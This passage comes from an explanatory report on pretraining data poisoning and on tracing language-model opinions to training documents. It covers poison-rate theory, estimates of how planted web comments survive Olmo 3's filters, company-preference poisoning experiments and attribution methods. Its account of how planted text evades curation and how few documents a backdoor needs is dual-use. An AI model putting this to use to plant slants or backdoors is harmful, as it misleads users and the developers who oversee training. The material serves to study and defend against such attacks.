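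Facts about hockey pucks are also a limited guide to political views. The additional corpus contained only the tested facts, so a 10% share of false text was both the poison rate and the topic share, which can differ enormously in a web corpus. The false text also came last in training, as the state news did in Waight and colleagues' experiment. The shift was weaker when Churina and colleagues asked the questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their errors were unclear answers and fewer were the planted ones.

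### A theory of when the share matters

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, provide mathematics that helps to explain why number and share can each matter under different conditions. They studied a simpler kind of harm, namely how much worse a model predicts ordinary text after training on a poisoned corpus. In models built like Olmo, the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

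Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

Here ε is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. With *a* = 1, halving the poison rate halves the harm, and with *a* = 2 it cuts the harm to a quarter. The fitted values of *a* were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

That is surprising, because *a* should be 2 if a model's error changes smoothly as the model changes. A well-trained model is at a minimum of its error. Planted text shifts the model by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the error rises with the square of that distance. To get other values of *a*, Halder and colleagues assumed that a few rare examples contain much of the useful information.

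They worked this out exactly for a simple statistical model in which each training example provides information about one of many separate features. A cap, τ, limits the influence of any one example. A high cap preserves more of the information in rare genuine examples, but it also gives planted examples more influence. A number *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rare, with a larger *q* meaning fewer of them. The results depend on how many genuine examples there are for each feature:

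| Genuine examples per feature | Harm at cap τ, leaving out constants | Harm at the best cap | With *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | τ^(−*q*) + ετ² | ε^(*q*/(*q* + 2)) | ε^0.5 |
| Very many | (τ^(−(*q* − 1)) + ετ)² | ε^(2 − 2/*q*) | ε |

In each row, the first term is the information lost by capping genuine examples, and the second is the effect of the planted ones. The best cap makes the two about equal. In the first row, this gives τ^(−*q*) = ετ², so τ = ε^(−1/(*q* + 2)), and substituting this into either term gives the harm in the third column. With *q* = 2, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 reduces the harm by a factor of 10 when genuine examples are scarce and by a factor of 100 when they are plentiful.

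When a feature has only one or two genuine examples, they can't outweigh a planted one, so the damage to that feature is large. The poison rate affects only how many features are damaged. That number is about the same as the number of planted examples, as long as they are rare enough that they seldom hit the same feature twice. When every feature has thousands of genuine examples, planted text influences each one only in proportion to its share of that feature's examples. One planted example is half of the total when there is one genuine example, but only 0.1% when there are a thousand.

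A trigger phrase resembles a feature with no genuine examples, and a much-discussed political question resembles one with very many. This is only an analogy, because the theory describes a loss of general quality, whereas a backdoored model can write well without the trigger and a slanted one can write well all the time. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, and they say that applying the theory to real language models requires assumptions that are not yet established.

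### How much would move a broad political view?

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested a broader political effect in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained copies of two Qwen 3 models on either 52,304 Wikipedia articles or the articles on the same subjects from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by xAI's Grok. Other language models then played left-leaning and right-leaning users arguing about political propositions, and the researchers measured how often the trained models endorsed a user's argument.

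After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model endorsed left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' arguments. A copy trained on Grokipedia endorsed left-leaning users' arguments 1.2 points less often, a shift of 14.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap in favor of left-leaning users was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The same articles shifted the larger model's endorsements less, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

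This shows that a large body of text can change how a model treats the two political sides across many subjects. The researchers used 52,304 documents, about 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but fewer might have worked. The extra training contained only encyclopedia articles, just as the additional training that shifted Llama 2's answers about China contained only scripted news. Being more open to a user's arguments is also different from holding a view, since a model could endorse both sides equally often and still lean left when asked directly.

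None of these experiments shows how much planted text would shift a broad political view in a model pretrained on an ordinary mixture of web text. Estimates for large corpora also depend on whether the number of planted tokens matters or their share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues changed narrow preferences with 100 million planted tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, a share of 0.1%. If the number matters, 100 million tokens would also be enough in Olmo 3's corpus, where they would make up 0.0017%. If the share matters, the same effect would take 5.9 billion tokens, 59 times as many. The higher figure is more plausible for widely discussed subjects, where planted opinions compete with more text, and a broad political view covers many subjects at once.

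Researchers could test whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training text matters by planting text on one contested subject in corpora of 10 billion and 100 billion tokens with the same mixture of other text. The smaller corpus would contain 1,000 planted documents, one copy of the larger corpus would also contain 1,000, and another copy would contain 10,000. If 1,000 documents shifted the model's view equally far in both corpora, the number would matter. If it took 10,000 to produce the same shift in the larger corpus, the share would matter, and a small group would have little chance of changing a large model's view on any subject that many other people write about.

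## Can text posted on other people's websites get through the filters?

In the poisoning experiments described so far, researchers mixed planted text directly into a corpus. Outsiders can't do that, so they have to get their text onto a web page that a crawler visits, and the page then has to pass curation. People with a political message but no popular website can still write comments on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach a training corpus and tested how the comments affect small models.

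Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), but it includes open comment sections and forums. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort pages by format. They found that comment sections and discussion forums supplied 8.3% of the text in a cleaned Common Crawl corpus, nearly as much as news articles (9.0%). The 8.3% covers only pages that are mainly discussion. A news story with a few reader comments below it would probably count as news, although its comments can also enter the corpus.

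### The chances of a single comment

Graf and colleagues multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for traces of commenting software and found comments on 3.4%. For the other two, they replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with short planted texts, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the steps used for Olmo 3. They posted nothing on real websites. The table shows what happens to a million crawled pages in this process.

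| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filter rates multiply to 5.5%, so the estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

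Graf and colleagues put it at 0.15% in their introduction, but their detailed figures give 0.13%.

This is the chance for a random crawled page, and most pages have no comments. For a comment on a crawled page that has a comment section, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. If opponents of the town bypass left 1,000 comments on such pages, around 40 would reach the corpus.

A real campaign would probably do worse, because the estimate assumes that every page with comments would accept a planted one. In a separate count of 372,883 comment pages, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If a campaign could use only those, the 0.13% would fall to 0.03%. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may also have bot defences that can't be detected from a saved page. Moderators also delete comments, and the crawler collects only those that are online when it visits.

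Sincere comments have similar odds of getting through the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, so some political arguments under news stories and blog posts are probably reaching training corpora without any campaign to plant them.

### Why the filters miss a single comment

The first step is text extraction. Olmo 3's extraction program, Resiliparse, uses simple rules to remove menus and other clutter from a page's code. Readers' comments usually sit in that code as ordinary text, so most of them get through.

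The rule-based filters then check each page's address, length, symbols and repetition. When Ettinger and colleagues built the corpus, the symbol rules alone removed 22% of all pages and the repetition rules 13%. Next, a language classifier keeps pages whose estimated probability of being in English is above 0.65. Another rule requires at least two very common English words. Finally, the quality filter drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic.

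A few of the filtering rules apply to smaller pieces of text. For example, they delete lines that contain stock phrases such as "items in cart" and drop a page if at least a fifth of its sentences look faulty. These rules target broken or commercial text, not political opinions.

Most of the other checks measure the page as a whole, so a short comment hardly affects the result. Suppose a simplified quality classifier gives every word a score and averages them. A 1,000-word article scores 0.6 per word, and a 40-word comment below it scores only 0.1. The page's score is

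(1,000 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1) / 1,040 ≈ 0.58.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the page passes and the comment enters the corpus with it, though the comment would have failed by a wide margin on its own. Even a well-written comment on a poor page is left out, because it cannot get the page past the cut-off.

Graf and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Replacing the original comments with planted ones lowered the pass rate from 7.2% to 5.5%, a drop they do not consider significant. About 11.6% of comment pages passed the rule-based and language filters, only somewhat less than the 15.3% of all the pages that Ettinger and colleagues started with.

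None of these filters checks whether a statement is true or who wrote it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the output of anti-AI tools in Common Crawl and similarly concluded in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that curation evaluates a document's format, not its correctness.

Deduplication made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation, but they used pages from a single archive. Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated across all their archives and kept only the latest of several similar versions, so a comment that a moderator later deleted would often be missing from their corpus.

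Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had passed all the filters. Planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of 300 pages, while strings of random characters like those used in gibberish backdoors survived in about 1%. Rewriting therefore removes gibberish much more reliably than it removes opinions.

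### Other pipelines would give other estimates

Graf and colleagues tested only the Olmo 3 pipeline, and the choice of text-extraction program can change which pages survive filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) extracted text from the same pages with three programs, then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, 61% survived with only one.

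It is hard to predict how a different program would treat comments. In *WCXB* (2026), a comparison of extraction programs, Resiliparse kept 22.8% of the passages it should have removed, while the stricter Trafilatura kept 6.6%. Trafilatura might therefore discard more of what surrounds an article, but Li and colleagues describe it as designed to keep varied kinds of content, including comments.

The choice of quality filter can nearly triple the share of public discussion in a corpus. Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used filters. One from the DCLM project, whose approach Ettinger and colleagues followed, raised the share of comment sections and forums from 8.3% to 12.4%, while FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, cut it to 4.4%. The DCLM filter also raised the share of text about politics from 7.9% to 12.4%, and FineWeb-Edu raised it to 8.5%.

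*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus built with the same extraction program as Olmo 3's but a looser English cut-off of 0.5. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that model's developers wrote their own extraction program, bought pages from private crawling companies and designed separate filters for each subject. The 0.13% estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to open corpora like Olmo 3's, but it could be well off for a commercial one.

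### Is 0.13% a lot?

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of crawled pages is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Wikipedia's is a share of the finished pool, after most crawled pages have been removed. About 15.3% of crawled pages pass the rule-based and language filters, and roughly 60% of those pass the quality cut-off, so about 9% survive. If every comment page on the crawled web carried a planted comment, the surviving ones would make up about 1.5% (0.13 / 9) of the finished documents, more than 20 times Wikipedia's share.

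Counting text instead of documents brings the figures much closer together. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, and the average web page in Olmo 3's pool has about 840. The planted comments would therefore make up

1.5% × 50 / 840 ≈ 0.09%

of the tokens, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. Even that assumes a planted comment on every comment page. A campaign that reached one such page in a hundred would supply about 0.0009% of the tokens.

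For a political campaign, the comments' share of the text on its topic is more informative. If 2,000 pages in the corpus mention the bypass and each has 840 tokens, they contain about 1.7 million tokens. The 40 surviving comments would add 2,000 tokens, or about 0.1%. Comments are therefore unlikely to dominate a topic unless almost nobody else has written about it. They might be enough for a backdoor, which can need as few as 250 documents. Graf and colleagues expect languages with less text online to be more exposed, but their estimate does not measure that risk because the pipeline they tested keeps only English pages.

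### Advertisements don't reach the data

Advertising also lets outsiders put text on other people's websites, so Graf and colleagues checked whether it could reach a corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the same Common Crawl archive. None contained a text advertisement. About 93% were empty, and the rest held image banners or code the researchers couldn't identify. Common Crawl saves a page as the website's server sends it, but advertising networks normally fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's code.

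Some crawlers run that code, so the researchers visited 10,000 pages again with one that does. Most advertising slots now filled, but 76% of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents the surrounding page cannot access. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two-thirds of that text was links that Google inserts when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code.

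The result applies to advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles, which publishers approve and often present like their own journalism.

### What planted preferences did to models

To test whether text of this kind changes a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models on Dolma 3 web text with planted statements that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. The researchers chose these rates themselves rather than deriving them from the comment estimate.

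They then fine-tuned each base model into a chat model on example conversations from Olmo 3's post-training data, which contained no planted text. Before and after this fine-tuning, they ran their name-swapping test with 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies and counted how often the model preferred the planted company. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the base models trained without planted text scored between 52% and 55%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

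| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | Chat model, 0.001% | Chat model, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest poison rate, every base model shifted by about 20 points, regardless of size, but the models still chose the planted company in fewer than three-quarters of the comparisons.

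At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, larger base models shifted more, probably because they processed more planted text. The smallest model's corpus had about 2.6 billion tokens, 26,000 of them planted, while the largest had 52 billion, with 520,000 planted. The number of planted tokens seems to have mattered more than their share. The 65-million-parameter model trained at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model trained at 0.001% each processed 260,000 to 290,000 planted tokens, and they shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. The pattern is only rough, because two other models that processed 520,000 and 600,000 planted tokens shifted by 11.2 and 16.0 points.

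Souly and colleagues found that the success of backdoors also depends on the number of planted documents. The number probably mattered in the Citroën and Renault case because few web pages compare the two, so the planted statements had little to compete with.

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest chat model kept 2.3 to 3.3 points across the three rates. It is unclear whether the largest chat models kept any of the planted preference, because a shift of 2 or 3 points amounts to only one or two of the 60 comparisons changing sides. Graf and colleagues give no error bars, and chat models trained without planted text differed by up to 5 points between sizes. Planted text without dialogue labels, which looks more like an ordinary comment, shifted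 the two largest chat models by 0.1 and −0.3 points.

Some of the apparent loss may come from how the researchers tested the models. They tested base models with text in the same format as the planted statements, but tested chat models in a chat format. A chat model might still have the preference but show it less in a different format.

The preferences that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted did outlast post-training. The amount of planted text can't easily explain why Graf and colleagues got a different result, because at the same 0.1% rate they used between 2.6 million and 52 million planted tokens for each pair of companies, while Zhang and colleagues used about a million for each comparison. Repetition may have played a part. Graf and colleagues planted only 40 different statements for each pair, so each must have appeared about 26,000 times in the largest corpus, and the models may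 have learned those sentences more than a general liking for the company. The two groups also used different post-training.

Commercial chatbots are far larger than any of these models and go through more post-training. If the trend in Graf and colleagues' results continued, a chatbot would show little of a preference that its base model had picked up from comments. But the trend rests on five small models, and the retained share did not fall steadily between the two largest. A preference between carmakers is also not a good stand-in for a political slant. The influence of a comment campaign would be easiest to detect in a base model, but the companies that make the most widely used chatbots generally don't release theirs.

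## Can a model's answer be traced to particular documents?

The experiments described so far began with a known source, such as state news or planted comments, and measured its effect on a model. To explain a finished chatbot's answer, a researcher has to work backward from the answer to the documents that made it more likely. The quickest method is text search, but it shows only where words occur. The most conclusive method is to retrain the model without the suspected documents. This is usually far too expensive, so researchers have developed several ways to estimate what retraining would show.

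### Searching the corpus for the words

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a tool that searches open corpora, including the Pile, through an inverted index, which lists the documents in which each word appears. A researcher can use the tool to count how many documents mention both "bypass" and "wildlife" without reading the whole corpus.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer and searches for its phrases in the full training data of Olmo 2. That data, including post-training, comes to 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. Finding a phrase in this list is like looking up a word in a dictionary, so the tool can check an answer of about 450 tokens in 4.5 seconds.

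Many short phrases in an answer will match something by chance, so the tool keeps only the least probable ones. It multiplies together the frequencies of the phrase's tokens in the corpus:

phrase probability = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₖ)

Long phrases and rare words both lower the product. For a 450-token answer, the tool keeps the 23 phrases with the lowest products and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones.

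Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. The model might have produced the same words without them, and a document making the same point in other words would not appear. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the second problem on computer code. When the researchers renamed the variables in a program, OLMoTrace could no longer reliably rank the original first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

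Opinions are especially hard to trace this way. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by a version of Olmo 2 and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, which explains part of the difference and also makes them hard to trace. If a chatbot answers "agree" to a statement about migration, almost every document in the corpus that contains the word "agree" is a match.

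### Estimating the effect of one document

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how an answer would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. They use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a text, so a less probable answer has a higher loss. The gradient of the loss, *g*, records how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. For an answer *a* and a document *d*, the score is

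influence(*d*, *a*) = *g*ₐ · H⁻¹ *g*_d

H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Where the loss curves sharply, one document can hardly change a parameter because the rest of the corpus constrains it. Dividing the score by the number of documents in the corpus estimates how much the answer's loss would rise if the document were deleted. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

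Suppose a model has only two parameters and trained on 100 documents. The answer's gradient is (0.6, 0.2), the document's is (0.5, 0.1), and the curvature is 2 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. The score is

(0.6 × 0.5 / 2) + (0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5) = 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19

Deleting the document would therefore raise the answer's loss by 0.19 / 100 = 0.0019. That would lower a probability of 40% to about 39.92%.

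Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models usually stop before that point. Among practical methods, gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian, while K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate it separately for each layer.

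Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made the calculation cheap enough for a whole pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, computes

score(*d*, *a*) = cosine of the angle between G(*d*) and G(*a*), where G = R^(−1/2) P (*g* / √V)

V is the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, so dividing by √V stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the score. P compresses the billions of numbers in a gradient to 65,536. R takes the place of the Hessian and reduces the weight of features that many texts share, such as the question template. The cosine prevents long documents from scoring highly just because their gradients are large.

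Chang and colleagues used TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4. For 51.5% of about 5,400 facts, at least one of the ten highest-scoring passages stated the fact. BM25, a text-search method that doesn't use the model, found such a passage for 84.5%. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's did.

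The passages that state a fact are therefore not always the ones that most affect the model. When the researchers asked for the native language of a man from Amsterdam, for example, the top passage TrackStar returned gave only his birthplace. TrackStar also returned some irrelevant passages, such as a podcast advertisement in response to a question about Cadillac.

The compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, the gradients for Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web pages would take up about 2,300 terabytes. That is expensive but possible for a large company, so storage alone does not explain why political opinions are hard to trace.

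### Why an opinion is harder to trace than a fact

Suppose a local councillor's birthplace appears on only one web page. A model trained on that page gives the right answer with a probability of 50%, compared with 1% for a model trained without it. Removing the page from the training data would raise the loss on that answer by ln(50), or about 3.9.

Suppose that 3,000 documents discuss the town bypass. A campaign wrote 1,000 posts against it, and other people wrote 1,000 documents against it and 1,000 in favour. Assume for simplicity that the probability that a model opposes the bypass equals the share of documents that oppose it, which is two-thirds. Deleting one campaign post raises the loss by only about 0.00017, while deleting the councillor's page raises it by more than 20,000 times as much. Even a small error in the estimates would hide the effect of a single campaign post.

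Adding up the posts' scores helps, but standard influence scores treat each document's effect as independent of the others. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this independence comes from the approximation and does not hold in real training. The table compares the summed estimate with the actual probability in the bypass example.

| Campaign posts deleted | Actual probability of opposing the road | Estimate from summing the scores |
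|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 500 | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.4% |

The estimate misses more than a third of the campaign's effect. Each deletion has a larger effect than the one before, but the scores measure only the effect of the first, and the estimate applies that figure to every deletion.

### Following the whole training run

Influence functions and TrackStar use the model's final parameters, although a document acted on the model at particular moments in training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the effect through the entire run. They give each document *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, which is 1 if it is in the corpus and 0 if it is not. If *f*(*w*) is the model's loss on an answer, then

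*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(1) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ)(*w*ᵢ − 1)

The sum runs over all documents, and *f*(1) is the loss with every document included. The derivative ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes when one document's weight changes slightly. To compute it, the researchers step backwards through every training update.

Researchers tested MAGIC by deleting a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model and comparing its losses with MAGIC's predictions. For Google's Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. Two established methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate when they deleted more of the data, because its formula is also a straight-line estimate. In the bypass example, such an estimate would give 56.4% instead of 50% even if the derivatives were calculated perfectly.

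Tracing one answer with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Tracing a model's answers to all 239 voting-advice statements separately would take as much computation as 700 to 1,200 training runs. Combining the answers into one slant score would reduce this to three to five training runs, provided that the score changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on language models only in fine-tuning, so its accuracy on a pretraining run with trillions of tokens is unknown.

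### Retraining without the documents

The reference standard is to train the model again without a set of documents S and compare the results:

effect(S) = average score with S − average score without S

Both averages should cover several runs, because two models trained on the same data in a different order will differ somewhat. If a slant score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Comparing the averages of 12 runs each would reduce that to about 1.2.

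If researchers suspect a single source, retraining the model without it can take less compute than MAGIC, because one run is enough to test the source's effect on any number of answers. Testing more sources takes more retraining, whereas MAGIC covers all documents at once.

Research on political slant has mostly tested the effect of adding whole collections of text to a model's training. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news or Reddit posts. After RoBERTa was trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, its score on the social scale of a political questionnaire moved from 2.97 to −3.03 (negative scores are liberal). This shows that the collection had an effect but doesn't identify which posts were responsible.

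Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used retraining to check influence scores for individual examples. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Retraining without a random fifth of the examples changed that share very little. Leaving out the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and leaving out the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They ran each test 12 times.

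The scores clearly contained useful information, but no small group of examples was responsible for the behaviour. Most of the harmful behaviour remained after the researchers removed the 1,180 examples with the highest influence scores. A political slant learned from thousands of similar posts would probably also persist after such a removal.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Several studies from 2026 tested attribution methods in cases where the right answer was known. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a certain grammar pattern or fact. For answers that only the first models got right, they checked whether influence functions led back to the removed sentences. For one grammar pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked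 sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% contained the fact in question.

Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact linked, such as Paris but not France. Deleting the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. The models often seem to have got facts right from scattered hints, so even a factual answer does not always have a clear source.

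Methods that rank documents by their influence on an answer do worse when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts so that they knew which documents taught each one. A popular method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when one document taught each fact, but found less than 10% of the right documents when 50 differently worded ones did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the questions reduced TRAK's success to nearly zero.

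The researchers found that the evidence in a document is usually in a few tokens and that averaging over the whole text drowns it out. Standard scoring also gives little weight to words the model already predicts well:

gradient of the loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next token. At *p* = 0.99, the token's gradient shrinks to a hundredth, which would affect a slogan that appeared thousands of times in the training data. Using the log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points. Counting only those tokens may help less with opinions, because no single word in an essay against the bypass contains its argument.

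A tracing method may also match the form of an answer instead of its subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, wrote the same questions in several answer formats. Gradients of examples in the same type of format had a similarity of about 0.4, even for unrelated tasks, while gradients for the same task in different types of format had a similarity of about zero. Someone who traced a chatbot's "agree" in a political questionnaire might therefore find other questionnaires instead of political writing. The study covered only question-and-answer examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary web pages.

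*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. It scores training examples by their effect on the strength of a concept inside the model, represented as a direction in its internal activity, instead of their effect on the loss on one answer. For the concepts "evil" and "sycophancy", removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. Researchers could try the same with a left–right direction, to trace the slant itself rather than the wording of one reply. They would first have to show that the direction captures political positions and not just political vocabulary.

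The methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between methods of different kinds was low and depended on the task. When two methods rank different documents first, at least one is wrong, so an investigator who used only one method could easily trace a slant to the wrong website.

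Even one method can give different results for the same data. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, found that swapping the order of two training images could greatly change the influence score of one of them. Accuracy also depends on training settings. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, adjusted a group of methods to account for the optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's parameters. The correlation between estimated and actual effects still ranged from 0.09 to 0.84, and was higher when the model learned in smaller steps.

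Results from an open model may not carry over to a commercial one. Paulo and colleagues found broad agreement between model families on which examples were harmful, but not on which were most influential. Influence scores computed on one model predicted the effect of deleting data best for that same model.

### Has anyone traced a political opinion?

Panda and colleagues also ran the test closest to politics. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a set of ordinary instructions plus 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden. The model gave 40% more negative answers about Biden than one trained without those examples, although the comparison used only ten questions. They then ranked all the training examples by influence. Their method placed over 60% of the Biden examples in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method and the 20% expected by chance.

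This is a success, but it would be of little use on a web corpus. The top fifth of Olmo 3's web pages would be 1.9 billion documents, and nearly 40% of the planted documents could still be outside it. The planted examples also made up a much larger share of the data than a campaign's posts would among billions of pages.

No published study appears to have traced a model's political opinions to individual documents at pretraining scale, except for work on Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare volunteers, which the next section covers. Ceron and colleagues note that most research on political opinions in language models examines outputs or post-training, which can't identify where the opinions came from. Researchers currently have better evidence about the effect of whole sources than of individual documents.

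### When the training data are secret

All of these methods need the training data, and most also need the model's parameters, so a company could use them on its own models. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's full training data could run OLMoTrace, so a company could let an outside auditor search its training data without making the data public.

Without such access, outsiders can test only whether a text was in the training data, for example with memorisation tests like those Waight and colleagues ran on state media. Panda and colleagues mention related tests that estimate this through a chatbot's public interface. Researchers can use an open corpus in place of a secret one, but Xu and colleagues found that models also match corpora they never trained on, so a match with the open corpus is weak evidence.

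Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing it.

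In the Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped themselves, ranked by the amount of content scraped, though smaller companies may list fewer. A company that crawled as many domains as Common Crawl's June 2026 archive contains would list about 3.4 million. An outsider could search that list for FreeRepublic, the Guardian or a known propaganda site.

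That would show which websites were included, but not the political balance of the text. The template doesn't require the amount of text from each domain, so two companies could publish the same list even if one used ten times as much text from the Guardian as the other. It gives only three size ranges for a text corpus, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A company that relied on Common Crawl could name the dataset without listing the websites in it. Readers can also learn little from a website's name about who wrote its text, since Chinese state phrases have spread to ordinary websites, and nothing about who posted in its comment sections.

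California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less detail about websites and no list of domains. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, when the data were collected and whether the developer used synthetic data. They may give the number of data points as a general range.

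So neither law would let an outsider check for a political skew. A random sample of the finished corpus would be far more useful, even if only approved researchers could see it. With a sample of 200,000 documents, they could repeat Ceron and colleagues' count of left-leaning and right-leaning text. They would still need to search the whole corpus to find a small organised source.

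## Have organised communities left a measurable mark?

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add information about the treatment of animals to Wikipedia. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) collected 125 of the group's edits on 115 pages and used data attribution to test whether the edits influence language models. They concluded that the volunteers have already shaped how the largest commercial models treat animal welfare, but their experiments support a much narrower claim.

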